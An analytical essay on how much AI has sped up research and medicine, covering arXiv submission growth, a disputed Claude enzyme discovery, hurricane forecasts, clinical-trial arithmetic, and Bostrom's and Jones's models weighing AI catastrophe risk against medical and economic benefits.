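In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before review, had to limit each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at a time (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and by about 40% a year from 2024 to 2026.

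The number of papers in these fields has grown enormously, but this overstates how much science has sped up. AI does make parts of research faster, but arXiv's explanation for the growth also includes more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles (Gault (2026)). Splitting one study into three papers triples a team's output without adding any findings. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submits many of the weak papers and takes up much of the volunteer moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result, so part of the extra output slows science down.

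Avasthi (2026) disagrees, arguing that people who work with AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the cap makes the scientific record depend on how much time moderators have rather than how much science people do. She is right that some of the growth must be real research, and a uniform cap can't separate it from the rest. Her objection also means that a fall in submissions after October would measure scientific output no better than the rise before it did.

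Submissions to arXiv rose to about 42,000 in October despite its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap counts only the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted. A single company can now also choose to raise the volume noticeably. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts equal nearly 2% of a month's submissions to arXiv, and their value depends on a handful of them.

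### Who found the enzyme system?

Counting discoveries instead of papers would avoid some of these problems, but people would have to agree on what a discovery is and who made it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that the model had found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of these, in viruses that infect bacteria, combined a known reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats that look like those in CRISPR. Laboratory tests by Anthropic's staff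 showed that infected cells copy the repeats into short RNA molecules. Nobody knows what the system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this work, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that he worried Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication. In October Mestre told CNN that he was not alleging deliberate copying and could not prove it. He thought it more likely that the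 search had involved more human guidance than the word "autonomous" implies.

Anthropic's technical report partly supports his view. According to Bot Mutiny, the search ran without human intervention, but the human authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin says such systems are good at "grunt work" under expert direction, and notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists (Recul).

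How much Claude sped up the discovery is easier to bound than who deserves credit for it. Even if Claude found the system without any help from Mestre's data, as Anthropic says, Mestre's team in Copenhagen already had it and would presumably have published, so Claude brought the news forward by perhaps months. If Claude had learned of the system from Mestre's drafts, the gain would be smaller still. Mestre's team also worked with Claude, so AI may have sped up its work too, though nobody can say by how much. The search did show that agents can go through an enormous database in a day and find something that interests specialists. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the result "genuinely intriguing".

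The value of the new enzyme system depends on follow-up research. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) cites a biologist's widely shared post, endorsed by the head of Eli Lilly, which argues that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery is working out what the genes do. The history of CRISPR supports that view. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but scientists did not use it to cut DNA at chosen sites until 2012. Amodei has proposed judging AI by how many discoveries on the scale of CRISPR it produces. Nobody can yet tell whether the new enzyme system is one, and it may take a decade to find out.

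### Hurricane forecasts

AI's contribution is much easier to measure in weather forecasting, because forecasters can compare an AI model's errors with those of the official forecast. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools.

If the official five-day forecast put a storm's centre 300 km from its true position and an AI model's forecast missed by 240 km, the AI model's error would be a fifth smaller. Such a comparison may well understate the gain over forecasting without AI, because the official forecasters can consult the AI model themselves.

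Forecasters can make this comparison quickly because satellites and aircraft show where a storm went within five days of a five-day forecast. One storm supplies dozens of forecasts, and every model predicts the same storm. The counterfactual gain is hard to determine for a drug or an enzyme, but here it is the difference between two measurable errors. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* makes a similar point, that most recent AI discoveries came in areas "where verification is relatively fast".

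Forecast accuracy is a proxy measure, because people benefit only if officials order evacuations earlier or better. Researchers would need several seasons to show that fewer people die. But forecasters already know how to use a better forecast, and it is far fewer steps from helping people than a protein's shape is from becoming a medicine. Like AlphaFold, DeepMind's hurricane model is a specialised scientific model, so a halt to frontier models alone would not necessarily have prevented it.

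### What totals can detect after a few years

Aggregate figures show large, fast changes in things that are already counted, such as arXiv submissions, but they can easily miss modest gains. If a fifth of biologists became 25% more productive, total output would rise by 5%. Spread over three years, that is less than 2% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth, which was about 10% a year for arXiv before 2024. The totals could therefore miss a gain worth billions of dollars.

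Later data will include more finished research, but the comparison groups are disappearing. Once nearly every scientist uses a language model, economists will have no group of non-users to compare against and will have to rely on differences in how heavily scientists use the models. What counts as a paper is also changing, so a rise in the number of papers in 2028 may not mean what it meant in 2018.

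Turning research into drugs is the slowest stage. IQVIA found that drug trials took longer in 2025, but AI had barely been used in those trials, so the finding is weak evidence about its effect. The proteins Hill and Stein studied offer a better test. Basic research on a protein whose structure has just been predicted might take a year or two, and traditional drug discovery then takes four to six years to produce a candidate. Counting from July 2021, AlphaFold's first effects on drug candidates should appear between about 2026 and 2029. If companies are still no more likely to work on those proteins in 2030, the extra basic research will have done little for patients by then.

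## Why stronger AI might or might not speed up cures

The results so far come from weaker AI than companies plan to build, so predictions about stronger AI rest on arguments about what slows medicine down and whether more intelligence would help. Amodei has made the fullest case that it would. Several drug researchers and doctors disagree, though largely about speed, since most of them expect AI to be useful.

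### Amodei's argument

Amodei draws on economics to argue that extra intelligence adds little to a task limited by something else, just as hiring pilots does not help an air force that has run out of planes. Research, he says, could be limited by missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, the laws of physics, and the speed of cells, animals and machinery. He accepts that these would hold back even a very able AI at first, but he expects it to find ways around many of them. For example, it might invent a cell experiment that replaces an animal one.

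Amodei has in mind AI that would work something like a whole research staff, choosing experiments, directing robots or people to run them, and inventing new instruments. Critics often think of AI as a tool for analysing data, and such a tool cannot turn bad data into good.

He then argues that a small number of discoveries, often general tools such as CRISPR, gene sequencing and mRNA vaccines, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. His forecast that AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, from about one a year, rests on four reasons:

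- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool.
- Many came from small or neglected projects, so money was not the main limit.
- Most do not depend on one another, so millions of copies of an AI could work on them at the same time.

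The first three reasons are suggestive but not strong. People who make several major discoveries also tend to have good laboratories and students. Delays look avoidable in hindsight, but biologists worked out what CRISPR does only after they had sequenced enough viruses to recognise viral DNA between the repeats, so part of the 25 years was spent waiting for data. The fourth reason matters most for AI, because a company can get more work done in parallel by buying more computers.

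Amodei blames much of the slowness of the last step, human trials, on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. A drug with a large effect would need fewer patients and could use faster routes to approval. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which reached patients in nine months, and thinks two months would arguably have been enough. He reasons that if a drug took about a year from start to finish and needed only a few attempts, 5 to 10 years would be long enough to transform medicine. He is very skeptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

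The vaccine trials had an unusual advantage, though, because so many people were catching the virus. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within four months. An equally good vaccine for a rare infection would take far longer to test.

### Better tools, fewer drugs

Jack Scannell's main objection is that drug research became far less productive even as researchers' tools improved. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (2026), the interviewer says the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950, a decline known as Eroom's law. Scannell says the decline stopped around 2010 and the number has been roughly flat since. Sixty years of halving at that pace adds up to a fall of about a hundredfold. One cause was that each new drug has to beat all the older ones, many of them now cheap. Stronger AI would not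 remove that cause, and each successful drug would make it worse by adding another one to beat.

Scannell's later work helps explain how better tools can fail to produce more drugs. Before testing compounds in people, researchers rank them with a laboratory model such as a cell culture or a mouse. The model's predictive validity is how well its results predict what happens in patients. It can be expressed as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. By Scannell's calculations, raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds.

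In a simplified calculation, raising the correlation between laboratory scores and real benefits from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as searching through 100 times as many compounds. Suppose both scores and real benefits follow a bell curve, and a company picks the compound with the highest score. On average, that compound's real benefit is its score multiplied by the correlation, with both measured in standard deviations above the typical compound. The best of a million compounds scores about 4.86, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. The search through a million therefore yields a benefit of 1.94 with a correlation of 0.4, and the search through 10,000 yields 1.93 with a correlation of 0.5.

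This is a problem for claims about AI that rest on how many candidates it can generate. Scannell says that feeding AI data from poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can ..." But the same arithmetic supports optimism if AI can make the laboratory models slightly more predictive, because small gains in predictiveness matter so much. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that try to do this, though he calls the wilder forecasts for AI in drug research "preposterous".

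### Slow answers and missing data

Daphne Koller, the founder of insitro, argued in a 2026 essay, *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, that the main thing missing is knowledge of disease. Insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* describes the industry as building "better keys" (drugs) for the "wrong locks" (biological targets). The argument suits insitro's business, which sells its skill at finding the right targets, but the evidence for it is good. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to the essay, cites a study of 640 new drugs in late trials. Of these, 54% failed, and 57% of the failures were for lack of effect and 17% for safety.

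Koller also explains why AI has improved so unevenly. According to Shaywitz, she says AI improves rapidly when feedback on its attempts is fast, accurate and cheap. Programmers get such feedback from a compiler, and mathematicians now get it from Lean, but a drug company may wait years for a trial to show whether it chose the right target. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley who carries a gene mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer, makes a similar argument in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She adds that most AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than AI company leaders do.

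Amodei would reply that a strong AI could gather the missing data itself. How plausible that is depends on how much is missing. Researchers learn what a gene does by switching it off and watching how the cell changes. Deep Phenotype estimates that doing this for each of about 19,400 genes in several hundred types of human cell would take around 10 million experiments, and that existing data fall short by a factor of about a thousand.

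That factor seems too large because it compares the number of gene and cell-type combinations researchers need with the number of genes they have tested, not the number of combinations they have tested. The largest such collection, released in 2026, covers 16 cell types. If it includes nearly every gene in each, it already has about 300,000 combinations, and the gap is closer to thirtyfold. Laboratories could plausibly close that gap within a decade, with or without much stronger AI.

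The more serious gap is between cells and patients. Most of the tested cells are laboratory lines that have lived in dishes for years, and few experiments cover different doses, times or stages of disease. Deep Phenotype reports that the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in human patients. Researchers have to study people to learn the rest, but they cannot freely take samples from a living brain. Transformer notes that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same tumour cell evolve.

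In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky goes further and denies that intelligence is the main limit. She is a doctor at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. She writes that, by some estimates, medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet cancer deaths and drug approvals have barely changed. She blames missing data, regulation and bad incentives, and argues that today's AI can already help with the parts of cancer research that do need more intelligence.

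Her evidence doesn't fully support her conclusion. Estimates of how fast medical knowledge grows are weak evidence of how many good ideas there are, and having more papers than anyone can read is a reason to want a more capable reader. Cancer death rates have also fallen by about 2% a year, which adds up to a third over 20 years. But survival has hardly improved for some cancers. Five-year survival for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, was about 20% when he fell ill and is 21.9% now.

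### Five-year survival, worked through

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo responds to an interview in which Amodei suggested that better drugs might cut trials to one year. She says he confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Doctors still have to find patients, treat them and wait for the results.

Suppose half of patients with some cancer live five years on the standard treatment, and a new drug raises that to 60%. A trial that splits patients evenly between the two treatments needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If hospitals enrol 390 a year, the trial lasts seven and a half years: two to enrol patients, five to follow the last of them, and six months in total to open and close the trial. The table shows how that changes under different assumptions.

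| Change | Patients | Months of enrolment | Months of follow-up after the last patient joins | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 24 | 60 | 90 |
| Better drug, with 70% alive at five years | 190 | 6 | 60 | 72 |
| Enrolment twice as fast | 780 | 12 | 60 | 78 |
| Validated marker, read after one year, replaces survival | 780 | 24 | 12 | 42 |
| All three | 190 | 3 | 12 | 21 |

This table supports Teslo's point. Doubling the drug's benefit cuts the number of patients by three-quarters but shortens the trial by only a fifth, because everyone still waits five years. Using the early marker saves far more time than the other changes.

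But researchers rarely wait for every patient to reach five years. In most survival trials they compare how quickly patients die in each group, and analyse the results once enough have died. For the drug that raises survival to 60%, they need about 340 deaths, which this trial would reach after 75 months. For the drug that raises it to 70%, they need only about 70 deaths, which the trial would reach in about two and a half years if hospitals kept enrolling at the same pace. This assumes the drug works from the start and the risk of death stays constant.

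Amodei is therefore right about drugs with very large effects, and Teslo is right about drugs that are merely more likely to work. A company could be certain that a drug adds three months of life and still need a long trial to prove it to a regulator. Teslo accepts that trials can stop early when a drug does overwhelmingly well, but says this is not a general solution.

Large effects also become harder to achieve as treatments improve. Once the drug with 70% survival becomes the standard treatment, a trial of a successor that raises survival to 80% needs about 590 patients for the five-year comparison, three times as many as the first drug's trial needed.

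The advantage shrinks for diseases that kill slowly. If only 10% of patients die within five years and a new drug halves that, researchers still need to observe about 60 deaths. At the same pace of enrolment, reaching that number would take about five years and nearly 1,800 patients.

Osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mainly affects older women, shows that long, expensive trials can deter companies from developing drugs even when animal tests predict human results well. Teslo notes that researchers have an unusually good animal model for the disease, and 83.7% of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But fractures are infrequent, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

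### Which limits could stronger AI remove?

Stronger AI could help most by improving the choice of drug targets, because most drugs that fail in late trials fail for lack of effect. Deep Phenotype reports that AstraZeneca's success rate from choosing a candidate to completing Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, after the company became stricter about its targets, doses and patients. A comparison of two periods cannot prove that the stricter rules caused the rise, but it suggests that judgement matters a great deal, which supports Amodei's view. Anna Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, hopes that AI will learn to predict how human cells respond to any disease-causing change, and so make targets easier to find.

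AI could also shorten the administrative work in trials. Deep Phenotype divides the 108 months from choosing a candidate to launching a drug into 54 months of treating and following patients, 26 of running the trials, 16 of regulatory review and 12 of laboratory and animal work. It assumes that AI can remove 40–60% of the time spent running trials and 10–25% of the laboratory and animal work, but none of the time spent on patient treatment and follow-up or regulatory review. This would save 12 to 19 months, or 11–17% of the total.

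These are assumptions, not measurements, and they don't account for better drugs. Amodei argues that stronger AI would produce drugs with larger effects, which would also shorten the 54 months. If that period fell by half, the total saving would rise to about 36–42%. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows how to design a drug with a large effect on a disease whose cause is unknown.

Laboratory robots are a less certain case. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology because experimenters constantly adjust to faint signals, and engineers cannot yet reproduce the human hand. Stronger AI would help control robots, but people would still have to build and test the machines. Even good robots would not shorten some experiments, and Kimmel gives the example of measuring a primate's lifespan.

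Long trials delay the first cures more than they limit the number that follow. If companies started ten times as many good programmes in 2028, patients would get about ten times as many new drugs a year in the late 2030s, even if each one took ten years. The wait matters more when each attempt builds on the last. In a decade, researchers can complete one attempt if each result takes 90 months, or five if it takes 21. Amodei's timetable allows "a few tries", so it depends on short trials.

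Faster cures also depend on finding enough patients for trials. Deep Phenotype reports that the average recruitment time for late-stage trials grew from about 13 months in 2008–2011 to about 18 in 2016–2019. If AI put ten times as many drugs into trials, they would compete for the same patients unless each trial became much smaller.

### Limits that need new rules

In his 2026 essay on policy, Amodei says that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through US and European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slower tests. These methods include predicting toxicity without testing several animal species, choosing doses by simulation, and using "synthetic control arms", in which data on other patients replace some or all of the comparison group.

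In the survival example, replacing the whole comparison group with data from past patients would halve enrolment to 390 patients and save a year. But past patients may have been sicker or received worse care, which are the kinds of differences random assignment is meant to remove. Synthetic control arms are therefore safest when the drug's effect is very large or the disease's course without treatment is very predictable.

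Teslo wants faster early trials more than lighter requirements for late ones. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, which can still halt an unsafe study. US trials usually need clearance from both a review board and the FDA. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as US sites. Early trials also supply the human data that AI needs, so speeding them up could help even if Amodei is wrong about the size of future effects.

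Both call for more early markers that regulators accept in place of survival or fractures. To validate a marker, researchers have to show across many trials that drugs which improve it also improve the final outcome by a predictable amount. Showing only that patients with better readings live longer isn't enough. Trusting a weak marker is a real danger, because most confirmatory trials for cancer drugs approved on early measures have not shown a survival gain.

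Transformer points out that AI could help validate markers that make trials faster, but its training data would have to come from trials run at the old speed. Some of those data already exist from older trials, so AI need not always wait for new ones. Teslo found that it took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a measure for osteoporosis trials, mainly because the data were scattered among companies, funding was poor and the process was slow. An AI could analyse the data quickly, but the companies would still have to share them.

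Companies have little reason to pay for validating a marker, because a validated marker helps every company in the field, including those that paid nothing for it. Scannell describes the same problem with laboratory models of disease, where rivals can copy a company's target once it publishes early results from patients, without having paid for the model. Public funding or rules on data sharing could change that.

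The Harvard Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) proposes conditions for using AI models in drug approvals. Developers should test the models against real patient outcomes, not only against other models, and reviewers should be able to see the models' training data and assumptions. Regulators should keep monitoring drugs after approval and still require a randomised trial when no other evidence is sufficient. These safeguards would take up some of the time that AI saves, but without them regulators could not tell which predictions are reliable.

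Rule changes cannot make a disease progress faster. Finding out whether a drug prevents dementia 20 years later, or causes harm after ten years of use, takes that long. A good biomarker would let patients have the drug during that wait, but with less certainty that it works.

### What evidence would favour each side

Drug approvals will settle the argument too slowly to be useful in the next few years. Several earlier signs would help.

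The first is how well AI predicts trial results. A company or university could use a frontier model to forecast the results of hundreds of Phase II trials and publish the forecasts before the results come out. According to Deep Phenotype, drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as others. The AI's forecasts would have to beat that simple rule to show a new understanding of disease. If the forecasts improved steadily with successive models, Amodei's case would be much stronger, even before any drugs developed with those models reached patients.

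The number of new targets is another early sign. Deep Phenotype reports that about 100 entered the industry's pipeline each year before the pandemic, but only 30 did in 2024. If AI makes it easier to find the causes of disease, that number should recover within a few years. If companies instead use stronger models to design more drugs for familiar targets, Koller's complaint will still apply.

The next thing to check would be how large the drugs' effects are. If Amodei is right, Phase III trials should get smaller, more of them should stop early because the drug works so well, and the gains should be too large to need fine statistical judgement. If success rates improved moderately but trials stayed as large and slow as before, that would favour Teslo. Javorsky's argument would be the stronger one if laboratories had plenty of promising drugs and patients still waited because hospitals, companies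 and regulators could not test them.

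## How benefits enter cost-benefit models

It will take years to learn how well AI predicts trial results or how large the effects of its drugs are, so anyone who weighs AI's benefits against its dangers today has to assume a figure for the benefits. Some economists and philosophers do this openly, in models that assume a gain in income or years of life. They then calculate the highest catastrophe probability (the chance that advanced AI kills most or all people) worth accepting to get it. There are few such models. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that economists have written little about extinction risk from AI, and that most of that work weighs the risk against growth.

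The model most directly relevant to medicine comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make extinction risk from AI an academic subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people who want long, good lives should launch AI far more capable than themselves. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so people would also die if the AI were never launched.

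Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people now alive. On an impersonal view, extinction is far worse, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. He leaves the impersonal view to future work, although in 2003 he used it to argue that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

### Launch now or never

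Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancy if superintelligence is launched immediately with life expectancy if it is never launched. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average living person has 40 more years, rounding the difference between world life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) and the median age (a little over 30).

In Bostrom's model, the average person lives about 1,400 more years with superintelligence. Healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries die at a rate of 0.05–0.08% a year. If medicine could keep everyone at about 0.07% for life, the average person would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or about 1,400. The figure therefore assumes that AI can reverse ageing in everyone. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because AI might also prevent accidents and infections.

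Let L₀ be the remaining years without advanced AI, L₁ the remaining years with it, and p the catastrophe probability. A launch gives people L₁ years with probability 1 − p and no more years otherwise, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀

The two sides are equal at the break-even catastrophe probability:

p* = 1 − L₀ ÷ L₁

With 40 and 1,400 years, p* is 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people would otherwise have. Bostrom also tries a case in which AI medicine adds only 20 years, and gets 33%. If it adds one year, the formula gives about 2%.

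These results describe only expected years of life. Bostrom told a critic that the model is not meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", because it leaves out many things that matter, including how people value extra years and who gets them.

### A small chance of a vast benefit

The three results assume that the benefit is certain, but nobody can be sure of it. Suppose AI medicine has only a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with 40. The average is then 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, and the break-even probability is still 25%. A certain gain of one year for everyone on Earth would be a great medical achievement, but its break-even probability is a tenth of that.

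The estimated benefit depends heavily on whether distant years of life count as much as near ones. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate, which makes each year count for less the later it comes. At his middle rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 are worth about 18, so the longer life is less than twice as valuable as the shorter one. The table applies both versions of his formula to several assumed benefits. The second row uses the lifespan of 150 that Amodei suggested in 2024, which would mean the average person has about 120 years left to live.

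| Assumed result of AI medicine | Average years left | Break-even probability | Break-even probability, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, certain | 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| Lifespan of 150, certain | 120 | 67% | 30% |
| 20 extra years, certain | 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 1 extra year, certain | 41 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 176 | 77% | 7% |
| 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 53.6 | 25% | 0.8% |

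In the undiscounted column, the result depends mostly on a small chance of a vast benefit. If the chance of 1,400 years of life is 0.1% instead of 1%, the break-even probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to about 3%. If the chance is 2%, it rises to 40%. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% would therefore favour a launch if the chance of near-immortality is 1% and oppose it if the chance is 0.1%.

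Past results are little help in estimating the chance that AI will reverse ageing. Nobody has yet reversed ageing in a person, so there is no success rate to extrapolate, and rentosertib's "biological age" readings are only a proxy measure. Success rates for AI-discovered drugs help to estimate whether AI medicine will add months or a few years to the average life, but even very good results there would leave the break-even probability low. The weak Phase II record doesn't justify putting the chance of reversing ageing at 0.1%, nor does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis justify 10%. The limits on biological research described in the previous section mostly affect how soon large gains could come, so they don't settle the figure either.

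Discounting removes most of this effect. In the last row, it cuts the break-even probability about thirtyfold, from 25% to 0.8%, because distant centuries add almost nothing. Health economists routinely discount future years, but many philosophers reject the idea that a year of life matters less just because it comes later. Data on drugs and materials cannot settle that disagreement.

Bostrom also allows for the diminishing value of extra years. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, so he uses a formula from health economics in which the value of a life rises more slowly than its length. With his middle setting and no discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. This lowers the break-even probability only from 97% to 93% if the 1,400 years are certain, but from 25% to 11% if there is a 1%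 chance of them.

Better quality of life has the opposite effect. If life after a successful launch were ten times as good as life now, the break-even probability for a guaranteed 1,400 years at a 3% discount rate would rise from 44% to 94%. Both the factor of ten and the 1,400 years are assumptions.

### Waiting for safer AI

People can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining catastrophe probability each year, while people keep dying at a constant rate of one in 40 a year. The best launch date comes when another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than the deaths in that year would cost. He derives

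t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the number of years to wait, p₀ is the catastrophe probability today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so r is about 0.105. The expression in square brackets is then 1.07, and the best delay is eight months. If the probability starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years. The next table keeps the same rate of safety progress and adds Bostrom's other assumptions one at a time.

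| Assumptions | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add 3% discount rate | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Add life twice as good after launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Add diminishing value of extra years | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

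Bostrom says the best delays tend to be modest, which is fair for this rate of progress if ten years counts as modest. With slow progress, the best delay can be very long. Assuming a starting risk of 50% and a 3% discount rate on future years, the best delay is 29 years if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 0.1%, the best delay is 142 years, by which time everyone whose interests the model counts would be dead.

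A further model by Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and much more slowly after that. The first 16 months cut the risk almost in half. The best pause once the system exists is usually between a few months and a little over a year, and in many cases it is also best to build the system sooner than people otherwise would.

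That advice depends on safety research progressing quickly at the end, which is a guess, since nobody has done that research yet. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule of launching after good results and waiting after bad ones. That rule only helps if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

### What a one-year pause has to achieve

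The formulas also give a rough test of whether a one-year pause is worthwhile. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the people alive. If AI medicine could have saved all of them and given them very long lives, losing them would be about as bad as a 0.75% chance that everyone dies. To be worthwhile, the pause would have to cut the probability of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points.

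If the medicine does less, the pause costs less. Someone who dies during the pause loses the extra years that AI would have given them, L₁ − L₀. A catastrophe costs the average person all their remaining years, L₁. With d for the yearly death rate, a pause pays if it reduces the catastrophe probability by more than

d × (L₁ − L₀) ÷ L₁ = d × p*

The threshold is the yearly death rate multiplied by the break-even probability.

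| Assumed result of AI medicine | Cut in catastrophe probability that justifies a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, certain | 0.73 percentage points |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years | 0.58 |
| 20 extra years, certain | 0.25 |
| 1% chance of 1,400 years | 0.19 |
| 1 extra year, certain | 0.02 |

The threshold falls as the benefit becomes less certain, but slowly at first. Cutting the chance of 1,400 years of life from 100% to 10% lowers the threshold by only a fifth, because a catastrophe would also destroy the very long lives that people might have had.

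This calculation is deliberately simple. It does not discount future years, and it assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone at once, that AI medicine would start saving everyone on the day of the launch, and that a one-year pause delays all of that by a full year. It also makes a pause look slightly worse than it is, because it counts the year's dying patients as saved even if the launch ends in disaster, and leaves out the extra year of ordinary life that a pause gives everyone before a possible catastrophe.

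Whether a pause clears the threshold depends on how much safety work gets done during it. If the catastrophe probability is 10%, a year of research that removes a tenth of it cuts it by one percentage point, which is enough for every row in the table. Research that removes a hundredth cuts it by 0.1 points, which is enough only for the last row. The case for a pause therefore depends on the rate of safety progress at least as much as on the size of the benefit, and nobody has measured that rate either.

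Bostrom's own timing model is less favourable to a short pause. With a 10% starting probability of catastrophe and the same rate of safety progress, launching at once is the best choice in his model. Most of the difference comes from the death rate. He converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual 0.75%. Because deaths are concentrated among old people, this overstates how many people would die during a short pause, though it becomes more accurate over several decades. Lowering the death rate from 2.5% to 0.75% reduces the probability of catastrophe above which delay becomes worthwhile from 19% to about 6%.

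### Growth against extinction risk

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models the tradeoff between higher income and the risk of human extinction. A planner can use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. The planner decides how long to run it before switching it off for good.

How long the planner in Jones's model runs the AI depends on how much people value extra income as they get richer. His first case uses logarithmic utility, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (Markus' Academy 2023, summarizing his lecture). In this case, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, during which incomes rise about 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches about one in three.

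The planner stops when a year of growth is no longer worth the risk. Growth of 10% is worth a tenth of a year's consumption, and a 1% risk is an expected loss of a hundredth of the value of a year of life, so the two balance when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones's figures imply that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption at the start. With logarithmic utility, incomes have to rise about 55-fold before that ratio reaches ten.

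The planner is far more cautious if the value of extra income falls off faster, even when the dangers and the growth rate stay the same. With relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer, and the same calculation ends the experiment after about four and a half years. By then incomes have risen by 57%, and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

In Jones's model, the planner accepts much more risk of extinction when AI reduces death rates as well as raising incomes. Extra income matters less to people who are already rich, but longer lives and extinction are both measured in years of life, so a gain in life expectancy can directly offset a risk of extinction. Medical benefits therefore count for more than economic ones in these models, and an argument against a pause is weaker if it relies on growth alone than if it relies on cures.

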